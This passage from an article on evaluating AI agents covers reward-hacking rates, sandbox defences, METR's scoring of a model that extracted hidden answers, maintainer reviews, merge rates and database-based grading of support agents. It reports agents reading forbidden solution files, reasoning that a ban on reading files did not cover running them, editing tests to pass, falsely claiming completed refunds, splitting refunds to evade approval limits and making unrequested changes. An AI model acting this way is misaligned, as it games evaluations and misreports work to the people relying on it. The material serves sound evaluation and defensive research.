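| Avoid any hacking vulnerability | 15.9% | 17.4% | 11.8% | 25.0% | 59.8% |
| Avoid exploiting an information leak | 5.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 5.7% | 52.3% |
| Don't access files with solutions or tests | 0% | 1.1% | 0% | 3.4% | 7.0% |
| Don't read this folder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.5% | 16.3% |

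Roth and colleagues consider the second row the most realistic, because an evaluator rarely knows in advance which leak an agent will find. At that level, every model still opened the files in more than a tenth of runs. Even under a precise ban, GLM-5.2 reasoned in one run that the instruction forbade reading the files but not running them. True rates of reward hacking may be higher, since the logs cover only the planted files.

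### Removing the opportunity

Because instructions aren't enough, the evaluator also has to limit what the agent can reach. Each of the usual defences stops something different.

| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the tests outside the agent's workspace | Editing the tests or writing code to fit them | Answers stored elsewhere |
| Restore the test files before grading | Edited tests changing the score | Code written for the tested cases |
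| Start each trial in a fresh environment | Reuse of work from earlier trials | Answers supplied with the task by mistake |
| Remove any history that contains the solution | Copying the fix from the repository | Other copies, including those online |
| Run a second, hidden set of tests | Code that works only on the visible cases | Copied solutions, which pass both sets |
| Compare which files changed | Unnoticed edits to tests or grading files | Cheating that changes only the program |

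In the date parser example, a hidden test with "2 May 2025" would catch the code that recognises only "14 March 2026". *Countdown-Code* (2026), which shows the agent up to three tests per problem and hides the rest, warns that failing the hidden tests isn't evidence of reward hacking by itself. An honest attempt can also miss a case. *BAITBENCH* (2026) makes comparing public and hidden results more informative by planting a shortcut in the public part of a dataset but not in the held-out part. An agent that relies on the shortcut should score well on the public part and worse on the held-out part.

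Removing the repository's history does little to prevent cheating if the agent can download the same code. *ProgramBench* (2026), which tests whether models can rebuild existing programs, gave models internet access but told them not to cheat. For the three stronger models, a majority of nine model judges flagged cheating in 20% to 36% of tasks, mostly for looking up source code. The judges disagreed with one another on 40% to 57% of tasks, so detecting cheating afterwards is a poor substitute for blocking it.

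The evaluator also has to check that a repair works. Luo and colleagues first repeat the recorded cheat on the repaired task, then run new attempts and audit any that pass. In one task, the repair blocked access to the fix in the history, and the old cheat failed. But a copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere, and an agent read it in one of seven new attempts. After the researchers removed that copy, they ran four attempts with each of two models. One attempt passed legitimately, and none accessed the protected material.

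The fresh runs also show whether the task is still solvable. In another case, three models had downloaded the same robot description from different sites, so the researchers blocked the network instead of individual addresses. Only one of nine new attempts then passed. Luo and colleagues tried this procedure on just three tasks, and a clean result applies only to the agents and number of attempts they used.

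### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

When an agent manages to cheat, the evaluator has to decide how to score it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. METR gives the model tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to its successes and failures, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. Transformer reports that METR uses over 100 tasks, which take humans from a few minutes to a day.

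METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | What the rule assumes about those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
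| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model would have failed without cheating |
| Drop the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The model would have done as well as it did in its other runs on similar tasks |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | The model would have succeeded without cheating |

METR doesn't consider any of the three measurements robust. Dropping the runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. The highest figure is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR judged that the model was not significantly ahead of the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

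The rule for counting runs with cheating can change whether tasks fall within a model's 50% horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves four without cheating, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% (4 out of 7) if the evaluator drops those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Tasks of this length are beyond its 50% horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two. If h is the share of runs that succeed without cheating and c is the share with cheating, the three rates are h, h/(1 − c) and h + c, which never decrease in that order.

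Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a team deciding whether to use an agent, because the user didn't get the work they asked for. But it can underestimate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Excluding the cheating runs can overestimate its ability if it cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve.

A report should therefore state its rule for scoring cheating and the cheating rate. Readers can then convert a simple pass rate from one rule to another, but to convert a time horizon they need the results for each task. The report should also give the denominator of the cheating rate. *Countdown-Code* uses the number of solutions that pass the visible tests, because a model that fails everything would otherwise appear never to cheat. The report should include the prompt as well, because METR believes the wording of the prompt and the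 task can affect how often models cheat.

### When the instruction permits the shortcut

Whether a shortcut is cheating depends on what the user asked for. If a maintainer asks the agent to copy the fix from a newer release, copying it is the task. If the maintainer asks only for the crash to stop, reusing a published fix may be what a good engineer would do. But if a benchmark is meant to measure whether the agent can repair the bug itself, copying the fix makes the result invalid.

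Small changes in a prompt's wording can change how often agents cheat. Phan and colleagues repeated a chess test whose prompt told agents to beat the "current best-in-class chess algorithms", which might seem to invite help from a chess engine. When they instead asked agents to demonstrate chess ability with other players, cheating fell sharply.

Whether reading Roth and colleagues' planted folder breaks a rule is also debatable when the prompt contains no warning, because the README describes what the files are for but doesn't forbid reading them. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 read the reference solution, disclosed this in its final report, and offered to redo the task without it. The pass is little evidence of whether Opus 5 could have solved the task alone, but it would be unfair to call the run dishonest. An evaluator who hasn't stated a rule can treat such a pass as unearned without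 recording a violation, and should add the rule before the next run.

### When a correct fix comes with an edited test

In *Your coding agent can cheat on its tests*, the blogger agnitripathi describes an agent that correctly fixed a bug in conan, a package manager for C and C++, but also edited a unit test to match its own code. The benchmark restored its test files before grading, so the pass was accurate, but the result didn't show the edit. The agent edited tests in three of its four passing runs. The sample was only eight runs from one agent, and the blogger was testing their own tool.

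Restoring the tests protects the score, but a maintainer who merges the agent's whole patch also gets its edits to the tests. Some edits are necessary. If an old test expects the date parser to crash on an empty string, a correct fix has to change it. But nothing in the request justifies deleting the test for "2026-13-45". Even if the code passes the restored tests, the maintainer would lose a check that could catch a later mistake.

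The evaluator can pass the code and separately list every changed test for a reviewer, who decides whether the request called for the change. If the task explicitly forbade editing tests, the run is a corrupt success even though the fix is correct.

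## Using reviewers' decisions to accept or reject code

Suppose the coding agent fixes the date parser by adding a 150-line module with its own parser class, settings file and cache. An empty string now returns None, everything else works as before, and every test passes. The maintainer would probably still reject the patch, because two extra lines in `parse_date` would have fixed the bug and the module is much more code to maintain.

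Maintainers judge whether a patch does what the user requested and nothing more, whether other people can read it, whether it fits the way the project already works, and whether it could break code that no test covers. Tests rarely measure these things. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents' attempts to make software faster, describes a rejection for poor fit. In the GitButler project, every entry in a list of branches fetched the user's name and email again. GitHub's Copilot agent added a service that stored them for 30 seconds. The maintainer closed the pull request within 90 minutes because the project already had a caching system.

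### METR's study of maintainers

METR's March 2026 study found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent patches that pass the tests. Four active maintainers took part: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. These three projects account for 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches from agents running five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. They worked on GitHub, in private copies of the repositories, and either accepted each patch or requested changes. METR didn't tell them who had written each patch.

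METR also mixed in 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged long before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, but rated about 85% as at least 80% of the way to a mergeable patch. Much of the disagreement was probably about finishing touches, where maintainers' tastes differ.

If good patches have only a 68% chance of acceptance, an agent's raw acceptance rate makes its work look worse than it is. METR corrects for this by dividing:

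corrected rate = share of agent patches accepted / share of known-good patches accepted

An agent with 34% of its patches accepted has a corrected rate of 34/68, or 50%. To compare these rates with test scores, METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would have rejected. The correction doesn't change the test score, because the tests pass all the human fixes. On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test score before the correction and 24.2 points below it afterwards. These gaps imply that the agents averaged about 58% on the tests and 23% with the maintainers, or 33% after the correction.

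Dividing by 68% assumes that reviewers never accept a bad patch. If they accept a share s of good patches and a share f of bad ones, and a share p of the agent's patches are good, they will accept

A = ps + (1 − p)f, so p = (A − f) / (s − f)

If A is 34%, s is 68% and f is 10%, then p is 24/58, or 41%, not 50%. METR's study gives no estimate of f. The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% interval runs from roughly 54% to 80%, which would put the corrected figure of 50% anywhere from the low 40s to the low 60s. METR's own intervals don't include this uncertainty.

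Maintainers who requested changes said whether the main reason was that the patch didn't resolve the issue, that it broke other code, or that the code was of poor quality. Some progress is visible in these reasons but not in the acceptance rate. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of its patches failed only on code quality, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet's had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models. Some patches passed the tests but didn't resolve the issue according to the maintainer, which suggests that the tests were weak.

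Each agent had one attempt and couldn't respond to feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise a patch after review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents couldn't produce mergeable work. The maintainers lacked *continuous integration*, the automatic tests and style checks that a project runs on every change, although METR told them the patches had passed tests. They may also have recognised some of the human fixes. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

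METR's assumption about failed patches may also exaggerate the gap. In a side check, the maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. But the sample was small and not random. OpenAI's audit also found faulty tests or descriptions in at least 16% of the benchmark's tasks. If more good patches failed the tests than METR assumed, the maintainers' true acceptance rate would be higher.

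The corrected gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the study can't show whether their gaps reflect the project's standards or the individual reviewer's.

### The earlier study of harder tasks

In August 2025, METR had made a similar comparison on 18 tasks from two large projects, stdlib-js and Hypothesis. Each task had taken human maintainers 20 minutes to four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its runs. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the patches, including four that had passed every test, and judged that none could be merged without changes.

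| Problem | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or incorrect documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other code quality problems | 64% | 50% |

METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to get a patch that had passed the tests ready to merge, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original work took. It describes these estimates as very rough.

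The August and March studies used different tasks and review criteria, so August's zero out of 15 isn't directly comparable with the much better March result. The human solutions in August averaged over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in March. The August reviewers also counted missing tests against the agent, though this alone can't explain the result, because every patch had at least three of the five problems. More importantly, the reviewers knew that an agent had written the patches and didn't review any human ones, so nobody knows how many human patches would have failed the same checklist.

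### A procedure for reviewing patches

A team can adapt METR's method to its own code:

1. **Hide the author.** Remove the agent's name, its standard footer and any leftover debugging files. Replace its description of the patch with the original request, so that reviewers judge the code and not the explanation.
2. **Mix in patches of known quality.** Merged fixes that the reviewers haven't seen give an estimate of s. Deliberately faulty patches give an estimate of f.
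3. **Use fixed reason codes.** METR's three codes are a good start, and "does more than the request" is a useful addition. A free-text comment explains the choice.
4. **Give some patches to two reviewers.** If they review a fifth of the patches independently, the team can measure how often they agree and notice if one is much stricter.
5. **Record the time.** Reviewers note how long the review took and how long they would have needed to write the patch themselves.

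METR also spread out patches for the same issue so that no reviewer saw two of them in one batch. It found no sign that seeing an issue again made reviewers stricter or more lenient.

For patch D, the attempt at the date parser that returns None whenever parsing fails, a completed form might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Request changes |
| Main reason | Breaks other code |
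| Comment | "2026-13-45" used to raise an error and now returns None |
| Progress towards a mergeable patch | 70% |
| Review time | 6 minutes |
| Time to write it from scratch | 10 minutes |
| Confidence | 9 out of 10 |

The two times matter because a rejected patch still takes time to review. If repairing patch D takes another five minutes, the maintainer would have been quicker without the agent.

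Suppose the reviewers accept 27 of 60 agent patches (45%), 18 of 20 known-good patches (90%) and 2 of 20 faulty ones (10%). Dividing the agent's acceptance rate by the rate for known-good patches gives 50%. Also correcting for the faulty patches that reviewers accept gives (45 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 44%. With only 20 patches in each control group, a difference of a few points between agents is weak evidence that one is better.

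### Merge rates in public projects

Arranging such reviews is expensive, but maintainers on GitHub already accept and reject agents' work every day. Several studies measure acceptance by *merge rate*, the share of pull requests that a project merges. Many of them use AIDev, a large collection of pull requests by coding agents.

The share of agent pull requests that projects merge depends on the sample, and so does the ranking of agents. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers 33,596 agent pull requests from 2025, of which projects merged 71%. The share was 61% in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), which considers only closed pull requests in projects with at least 500 GitHub stars. Qi and colleagues selected 1,262 attempts to improve performance, and projects had merged 57% of those that were closed.

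| Agent | All kinds of task (*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*) | Performance fixes (Qi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 83% | 73% |
| Cursor | 65% | 42% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 73% |
| Devin | 54% | 30% |
| Copilot | 43% | 50% |

A statistical model in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) ranks Claude first at 84.3%, compared with 73.5% for Codex, but these figures are not a reliable basis for choosing between the two.

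Humans do better on the same measure. Peng, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*, compared 1,130 performance pull requests by agents with 1,130 by humans, all submitted up to June 2026. They selected projects by the same rules for both groups and matched the groups by week. Projects merged 54.4% of the agents' pull requests and 73.3% of the humans'.

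### What a merge depends on besides quality

Part of the difference between agents' merge rates comes from the work people give them. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, projects merged 84% of agents' documentation changes but only 55% of their performance changes. Suppose two agents match these averages. One does 80 documentation tasks and 20 performance tasks, and the other does the reverse. Their merge rates will be 78% and 61%, although neither agent is better than the other at either kind of task.

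Who can merge the code also matters. Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own accounts, so somebody else has to merge them. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the person running the agent, who often has the right to merge. Qi and colleagues found that these people made 81% to 95% of the merges of their own agents' performance fixes, depending on the agent. They made 209 of these 306 merges within an hour, almost always without a written comment. One such patch was meant to store an audio display's frequency data so that zooming wouldn't recompute it. The owner merged it after four minutes, but the code never saved the value it later checked for, so it still recomputed the data every time.

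Projects also differ in how they treat agents. Projects that had merged at most 40% of their earlier agent pull requests merged 33% of the performance fixes, while those that had merged over 90% merged 84%. Qi and colleagues also fitted a model that controls for the agent, the size of the patch and many other features. In that model, the odds of a merge were about 14 times as high in a project that had merged all of its earlier agent pull requests as in one that had merged none. Some of this difference could still reflect quality, because an agent that suits a particular project will build up a good record there.

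In the crewAI project, the AI agent Devin proposed deleting two lines that, according to its pull request description, duplicated tool results in a prompt. Nobody approved the change, and Devin closed the pull request after eight days. Four weeks later, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the change seven minutes later, and the developer merged it.

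Rejections are therefore hard to interpret. Qi and colleagues found no stated reason for 61% of them, and Devin had automatically closed some of its own pull requests for inactivity. According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), earlier work found that most rejections happened because reviewers abandoned the pull request, it was a duplicate, or its build or tests failed. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study in which only 35.7% of rejected pull requests showed a clear failure by the agent.

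Merges may also involve less scrutiny than METR's maintainers gave. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites another study in which 61.4% of agent pull requests had no record of human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in AI research projects, the share of pull requests with a human review was typically 8.1 percentage points lower when AI wrote the code. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

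There is only weak evidence that a persuasive description can get code merged that should have been rejected. Across all agents, rejected performance fixes had longer descriptions than merged ones, with a median of 271 words against 97. This reflects the agents' different styles, since Codex writes about 40 words and has a high merge rate, while Copilot writes about 390 and has a lower one. Within each of the three largest agents, length, bold text and numerical claims made no detectable difference to whether a fix was merged. A proper test would attach different descriptions to the same patch, much as *Gaming the Judge* varied agents' thoughts.

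Acceptance does carry some information about the patch. Qi and colleagues found that deletions made up 26% of the changed lines in merged fixes and 15% in rejected ones, and the difference held within the same agent and project. Maintainers seem to prefer patches that replace existing code to ones that mostly add new code. The researchers also gave a model 40 pairs of fixes without the outcomes, each with one merged and one rejected fix from the same project and agent. The model preferred the merged fix in 33 pairs, but it may have seen some of these public pull requests in training, and some merged fixes had already been improved during review.

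A merge doesn't prove the patch works. The researchers reran 30 merged performance fixes and found 18 delivered the improvement, 3 improved less than claimed, and 9 showed no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 changed the program's behaviour in ways their descriptions didn't mention. One changed a limit on how often clients could send requests, which let a blocked client through again once more than 1,024 clients were active. The researchers picked fixes they could run in isolation, so these shares may not hold for merged fixes in general.

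A team can remove some of these distortions by comparing agents within one project and one kind of task. It should also report self-merges separately and treat unexplained closures as undetermined. Qi and colleagues compared agents with humans in five projects and found merge rates of 41% for agents and 80% for humans. When they counted only merges by someone other than the author, the rates were 39% for agents and 35% for humans. Most of the humans' apparent advantage came from merging their own pull requests without approval.

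### What happens after the merge

Later events can reveal mistakes that the reviewer missed. Evaluators usually follow three signals.

| Signal | What it may indicate | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The project reverts the change | The change caused serious trouble | Many defects lead to a repair instead, or go unnoticed |
| Someone fixes the same code soon afterwards | The patch was wrong or incomplete | The fix may concern an older fault |
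| The added lines disappear or change | The code needed rework | People also change good code to add features |

If the maintainer edits `parse_date` a month later to accept "14 March 2026", the edit may replace the agent's lines even though the agent did nothing wrong. But if the edit restores the error for "2026-13-45", the original patch was faulty. An evaluator therefore has to find out why the code changed. One study cited in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that developers most often modify AI-generated files to extend features and human-written files to fix bugs. It also found that humans do about 83% of the maintenance on AI-generated files, work that the merge rate doesn't measure.

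Studies of code survival reach different conclusions partly because some track single lines while others track files or whole pull requests, and some count any later edit as a change. *Will It Survive?* (2026) cites a study that counted later commits over 90 days to the most-changed file in each pull request. No agent's pull requests needed more of these commits than humans' did, although projects reverted Devin's pull requests more often. In its own analysis, *Will It Survive?* compares agents' lines with human lines in the same project and gives every pull request equal weight, so that a few huge ones don't dominate the result.

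*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks these signals inside a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, active developers were opening 44.3 pull requests a month on average, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%. The researchers call this essentially flat, although the share left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%.

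A merge in 2026 was weaker evidence of careful human approval than a merge in 2024, so those figures alone don't establish that the company doubled its output without losing quality. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, while automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Each reviewer was also handling about twice as many pull requests as before.

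The low revert rate is some reassurance, but the number of problems can still grow as volume rises. At April 2026 levels of AI use, the researchers estimate that reverts per developer had increased 1.4 times and all pull requests 1.8 times. They also looked for repairs after a merge. In the 7 or 14 days after an AI-written pull request, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature. The researchers couldn't tell whether those fixes touched the same files, and some faults take longer than two weeks to appear. They conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, but they can't rule out defects, incidents or maintenance costs that these measures miss.

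## Checking whether a customer's problem was resolved

A maintainer can reject a bad patch before it does harm, but a support agent's refund takes effect at once, and the customer may be the first to notice a mistake. In a test, the evaluator can compare the shop's records with the ones a correct agent would have left. In live service nobody has prepared those records, so the evaluator has to work from partial evidence, such as whether the customer comes back.

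### Comparing the database with a goal state

τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark by Yao and colleagues, has a simulated shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, according to Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), who built its successor, *τ²-bench*. The agent gets a written policy and 13 tools, six that read the database and seven that change it. A second model plays the customer. It has private instructions about who it is and what it wants, and the agent has to find these out by asking.

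Each task also has a *goal state*, the database as it should look at the end. An annotator lists the correct actions in advance, and the benchmark applies them to a fresh copy of the database to produce the goal state. The trial passes if the agent's database matches the goal state and the agent has told the customer any facts the task requires.

For the kettle refund, suppose the customer paid with a card ending in 4417 and also has a coffee subscription. The table compares four trials with the goal state.

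| | Refunds table | Subscription | Comparing everything | Checking only for the refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | Empty | Active | | |
| Goal state | $80 to card 4417 | Active | | |
| Correct refund | $80 to card 4417 | Active | Pass | Pass |
| No refund, but the agent claims one | Empty | Active | Fail | Fail |
| Refund to the wrong card | $80 to card 9052 | Active | Fail | Fail |
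| Correct refund and a cancelled subscription | $80 to card 4417 | Cancelled | Fail | Pass |

The result of the last trial depends on how much of the database the evaluator compares. τ-bench compares all of it, so the trial fails because of the cancelled subscription. But it gets the same score as the trial with no refund, although the shop would have to repair quite different damage.

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a case like the second trial. A travel agent says it has added a quiet-room request to a hotel booking, but the booking's list of special requests is still empty. ThinkingBox detects this by comparing *hashes*, short codes computed from the full contents of each database. The agent also has to warn the customer that the hotel can't guarantee a quiet room. No database row records that warning, so a model judge decides only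 whether the agent gave it.

The comparison shows whether a run failed but not why, so the evaluator has to look for the reason in the tool record. When Microsoft sorted its failed runs by main cause, an average of 77.5% involved a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup that the agent didn't recover from. In another 12.1%, the agent made a wrong change, and in 2.5% it never attempted the change.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) measured how much a grader misses by reading only the agent's replies. Its 555 business tasks also check the agent's actions and the resulting records. Grading on replies alone overstated the success rates of the four systems compared by 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points. In one trial, the agent gave the right reply and took the right actions in the right order, but completed a $15.50 purchase twice. Only the database check caught this, because the customer's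 loyalty balance was 310 instead of 155.

### When the customer can act too

When fixing a problem requires restarting the phone or turning off airplane mode, a phone company's support agent may have to ask the customer to do it. τ²-bench adds a telecom support desk where the simulated customer has 30 tools for operating a simulated phone. If the agent asks what the status bar shows, the model playing the customer can call a tool and report the result instead of inventing an answer.

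Barres and colleagues build the telecom tasks by combining small faults. Each fault comes with a function that causes it, the actions that repair it, and an *assertion*, a condition that must hold at the end. For example, a function turns airplane mode on, the customer can turn it off, and the assertion is that the phone has service. The combinations give 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. A program confirms that the listed repairs solve each task and that no task is solved until all its repairs are complete.

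This method reduces annotation errors and accepts any fix that gets the phone working. However, the telecom tasks use only assertions, so they check less than a full comparison does. An agent that restores service but also makes an unnecessary change to the account could still pass.

In the original experiments, GPT-4.1 completed 74% of the retail tasks, 56% of the airline tasks and 34% of the telecom tasks. Its telecom score was 18 percentage points higher when it could operate the customer's phone directly, so guiding the customer was a large part of the difficulty.

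Newer models have almost solved the telecom tasks. The top score on Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom* leaderboard is 99.1%, or about one failure in 114 tasks, so the benchmark can no longer distinguish between the best models. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, has since released τ³-bench, which includes harder banking tasks. EvalScope's *tau3 bench* documentation lists 97 of them, and the agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents.

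Sierra reported that the best model completed about 25% of the banking tasks when the benchmark was released, and 40% when it received the exact documents it needed. Qwen3.8 Max now has the top score on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking* leaderboard, at 51.3%, though the two tests may have given the models different search tools. Customer support was the hardest of the nine business areas in CRM-Agent-Bench, where sixteen systems averaged 56% and the best reached 68%.

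### Wrong goal states

Errors in the annotator's list of correct actions can make the comparison give the wrong result. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page reports known faults in the grading or wording of 24 of the 50 airline tasks. The leaderboard also offers a version without these faults, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and describes the kinds it removed. Some goal states contain the wrong passenger details. Others require the agent to cancel a flight that the policy forbids cancelling, so an agent that follows the policy fails.

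τ³-bench includes more than 75 corrections to earlier tasks, many of them from outside audits. A model's score on the corrected tasks therefore isn't directly comparable with an older model's score on the originals.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026) used two models to rate τ³-bench's 50 airline tasks. On a scale of 1 to 10, the models gave averages of 3.5 to 5.3 for how well the expected behaviour fitted the customer's request and the policy. The models may have given low ratings because the annotations often state only the final outcome, such as whether to approve a cancellation, and leave out the steps. The ratings therefore don't establish that many tasks are still wrong.

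Koren and colleagues also measured what share of the policy's rules had at least three tasks that would break them. It was 31% according to one judge and 46% according to the other. A high score may therefore reveal little about how an agent handles many of the rules, even if every goal state is correct.

A software fault can also affect both databases in the same way, so comparing them doesn't reveal it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found such a fault when it adapted the banking tasks. The original database had no table for one kind of report, so the tool that filed the report silently saved nothing. The institute notes that this didn't affect scoring, because the same code built both databases. That is true for an agent that filed the report, but an agent that skipped it would have left the same database and passed unless another check caught the omission. Running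 the correct actions and confirming that the expected row appears would expose such a fault.

### Customers who go off script

The simulated customer is a model too, and it makes mistakes. Barres and colleagues had two people check each conversation in a set where GPT-4.1 played the customer. They found at least one customer error in 47% of the airline conversations, 40% of the retail ones and 16% of the telecom ones. Most of the errors were harmless, but some made the task impossible, for example because the customer asked for something that contradicted its instructions. This happened in 13% of the airline conversations, 12% of the retail ones and 6% of the telecom ones.

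At the airline rate, even a perfect agent would score only about 87%. If the errors were independent, it would pass all four trials of a task 57% of the time (0.87⁴), so the customer's mistakes would make the agent look unreliable on pass^k. Newer models may follow their instructions better, but an evaluator should still read a sample of failed conversations and rerun those where the customer caused the failure.

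Barres and colleagues attribute the lower telecom rate to the simulated phone, which limits what the customer can do and say. The same approach could work for the kettle. If the simulated customer could look up the card statement, it could report what the statement showed when the agent claimed to have paid.

### Good solutions that the goal state rejects

An agent can also fail a comparison by solving the problem in a way the annotator didn't foresee. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 found a policy loophole in a τ²-bench task about booking a flight. The trial counted as a failure, although Anthropic considers the solution better for the user than the expected one.

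Whether the goal state was wrong in such a case depends on what the company wants. Suppose the shop requires a supervisor to approve refunds above $75, and the agent refunds the full $80 for the kettle in two payments of $40. The agent has broken no written rule. But the shop probably set the limit so that a person would review larger refunds, and splitting the payment defeats that purpose.

The evaluator can't tell from the database whether a split refund is acceptable, so someone responsible for the policy has to decide. If the shop accepts split refunds, the evaluator adds a second goal state to the test. If it doesn't, the shop should say so in the policy. A corrupt success, where the agent breaks a written rule, needs a separate check on the agent's conduct.

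### Unrequested changes as a separate check

Even a full comparison misses some unrequested changes. The agent may reverse a change before the conversation ends, or do something the database doesn't record, such as emailing the wrong customer. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore grades unrequested changes separately. Its benchmark, SABench, has 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a list of conditions for success and a separate list of changes the user authorised.

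The grader is a program that works through the tool record:

1. It collects every successful action that changed something and ignores lookups and failed calls.
2. It replays those changes on the original data and checks whether the result meets the conditions for success.
3. It removes the authorised changes from the list, and any that remain are *collateral damage*.

Written as a formula, with W for the changes the agent made, A for those the user authorised and B for routine bookkeeping, this is

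collateral damage = W \ (A ∪ B)

where the backslash means "everything in W that is not in the other set". The only bookkeeping allowed is marking an email as read when the agent also did something else with it, such as replying.

In one task, the user asks the agent to answer a client's complaint about a software timeout. Four of the eleven models tested sent the reply and also commented on a linked support ticket. They completed the task, but the comment counts as collateral damage because nobody asked for it. The program labels the damage internal because only people in the company can see the comment, whereas an email to the wrong client would be external.

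The eleven models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. Among runs that met the conditions for success, the share was 12.8%, but this includes ambiguous tasks, such as a request to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when she has sent two with that subject. The agent should ask which one the user means, so these tasks have no conditions for success and every run passes by default. They account for 192 of the 252 successful runs with unauthorised changes. Without them, the share falls to 4.1%, which is a better estimate of how often an agent completes a clear request and also does something extra.

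Models with similar success rates made unauthorised changes at very different rates. DeepSeek V3.2 met the conditions in 87.6% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 88.1%, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs, compared with 7.5% for GPT-5.4. These figures come from office tasks that each model ran once, so they may not apply to a refund desk.

People don't always agree on what a request permits. Three annotators judged 106 possible changes without seeing the program's verdicts, and had no clear majority on 28 of them. On the remaining 78, the majority agreed with the program on 72. In the other six, the program had flagged a change that the majority considered authorised, so it is probably a little too strict.

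The researchers also told three models to ask before writing to anyone outside the company or changing anything the user hadn't named. This cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% but lowered the success rate by 13 to 17 points. Part of that loss may occur because nobody in the test answers the agent's question. A real customer could reply "yes" and let the agent continue.

*SABER* (2025), which analyses runs on τ-bench, also separates actions that change something, such as issuing a refund, from those that don't. For the kettle, an evaluator would authorise one refund of $80 to card 4417 and an update to the support ticket. In the fourth trial, the refund would then pass the check, but the cancelled subscription would fail it.

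Banerjee and colleagues instead list the records that must not change. Such a list is shorter, but it catches only the damage its author anticipated. Their benchmark also penalises an agent for attempting a forbidden action even if the tool rejects it. Comparing databases would not reveal such an attempt.

### What "resolved" means in live service

Real customers bring problems that nobody has annotated, so a company has to choose another sign of success. The choice affects how good its agent looks, because some definitions count a customer's silence as success.

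| Definition of a resolved problem | Does silence count as success? | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The ticket is closed | Yes, if tickets close automatically after a period without a reply | The agent or a timer can close a ticket while the problem remains |
| No human joined the conversation | Yes | The customer may have given up, or found no way to reach a person |
| The customer stopped replying | Yes, by definition | The customer may have phoned instead |
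| The customer confirmed that the problem is solved | No | The customer may be relying on what the agent said |
| The customer didn't return with the same problem within a set period | Yes, unless the company also checks its records or asks the customer | The customer may have taken their business elsewhere |

Suppose the kettle refund fails, but the agent says, "I have refunded $80 to your card. Is everything sorted now?" The customer answers, "Yes, thanks," and the ticket closes. The first four definitions all count this as a resolution, including the one that requires a confirmation, because the customer can't yet see that the money is missing. The last definition can catch the failure, but only if the customer notices and writes again within the period.

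Scoring agents by how many conversations never reach a human also penalises correct transfers. τ²-bench includes tasks that the agent can't solve alone and must hand to a person. In live service, such a transfer would lower the agent's score, while keeping the customer talking until they gave up would raise it.

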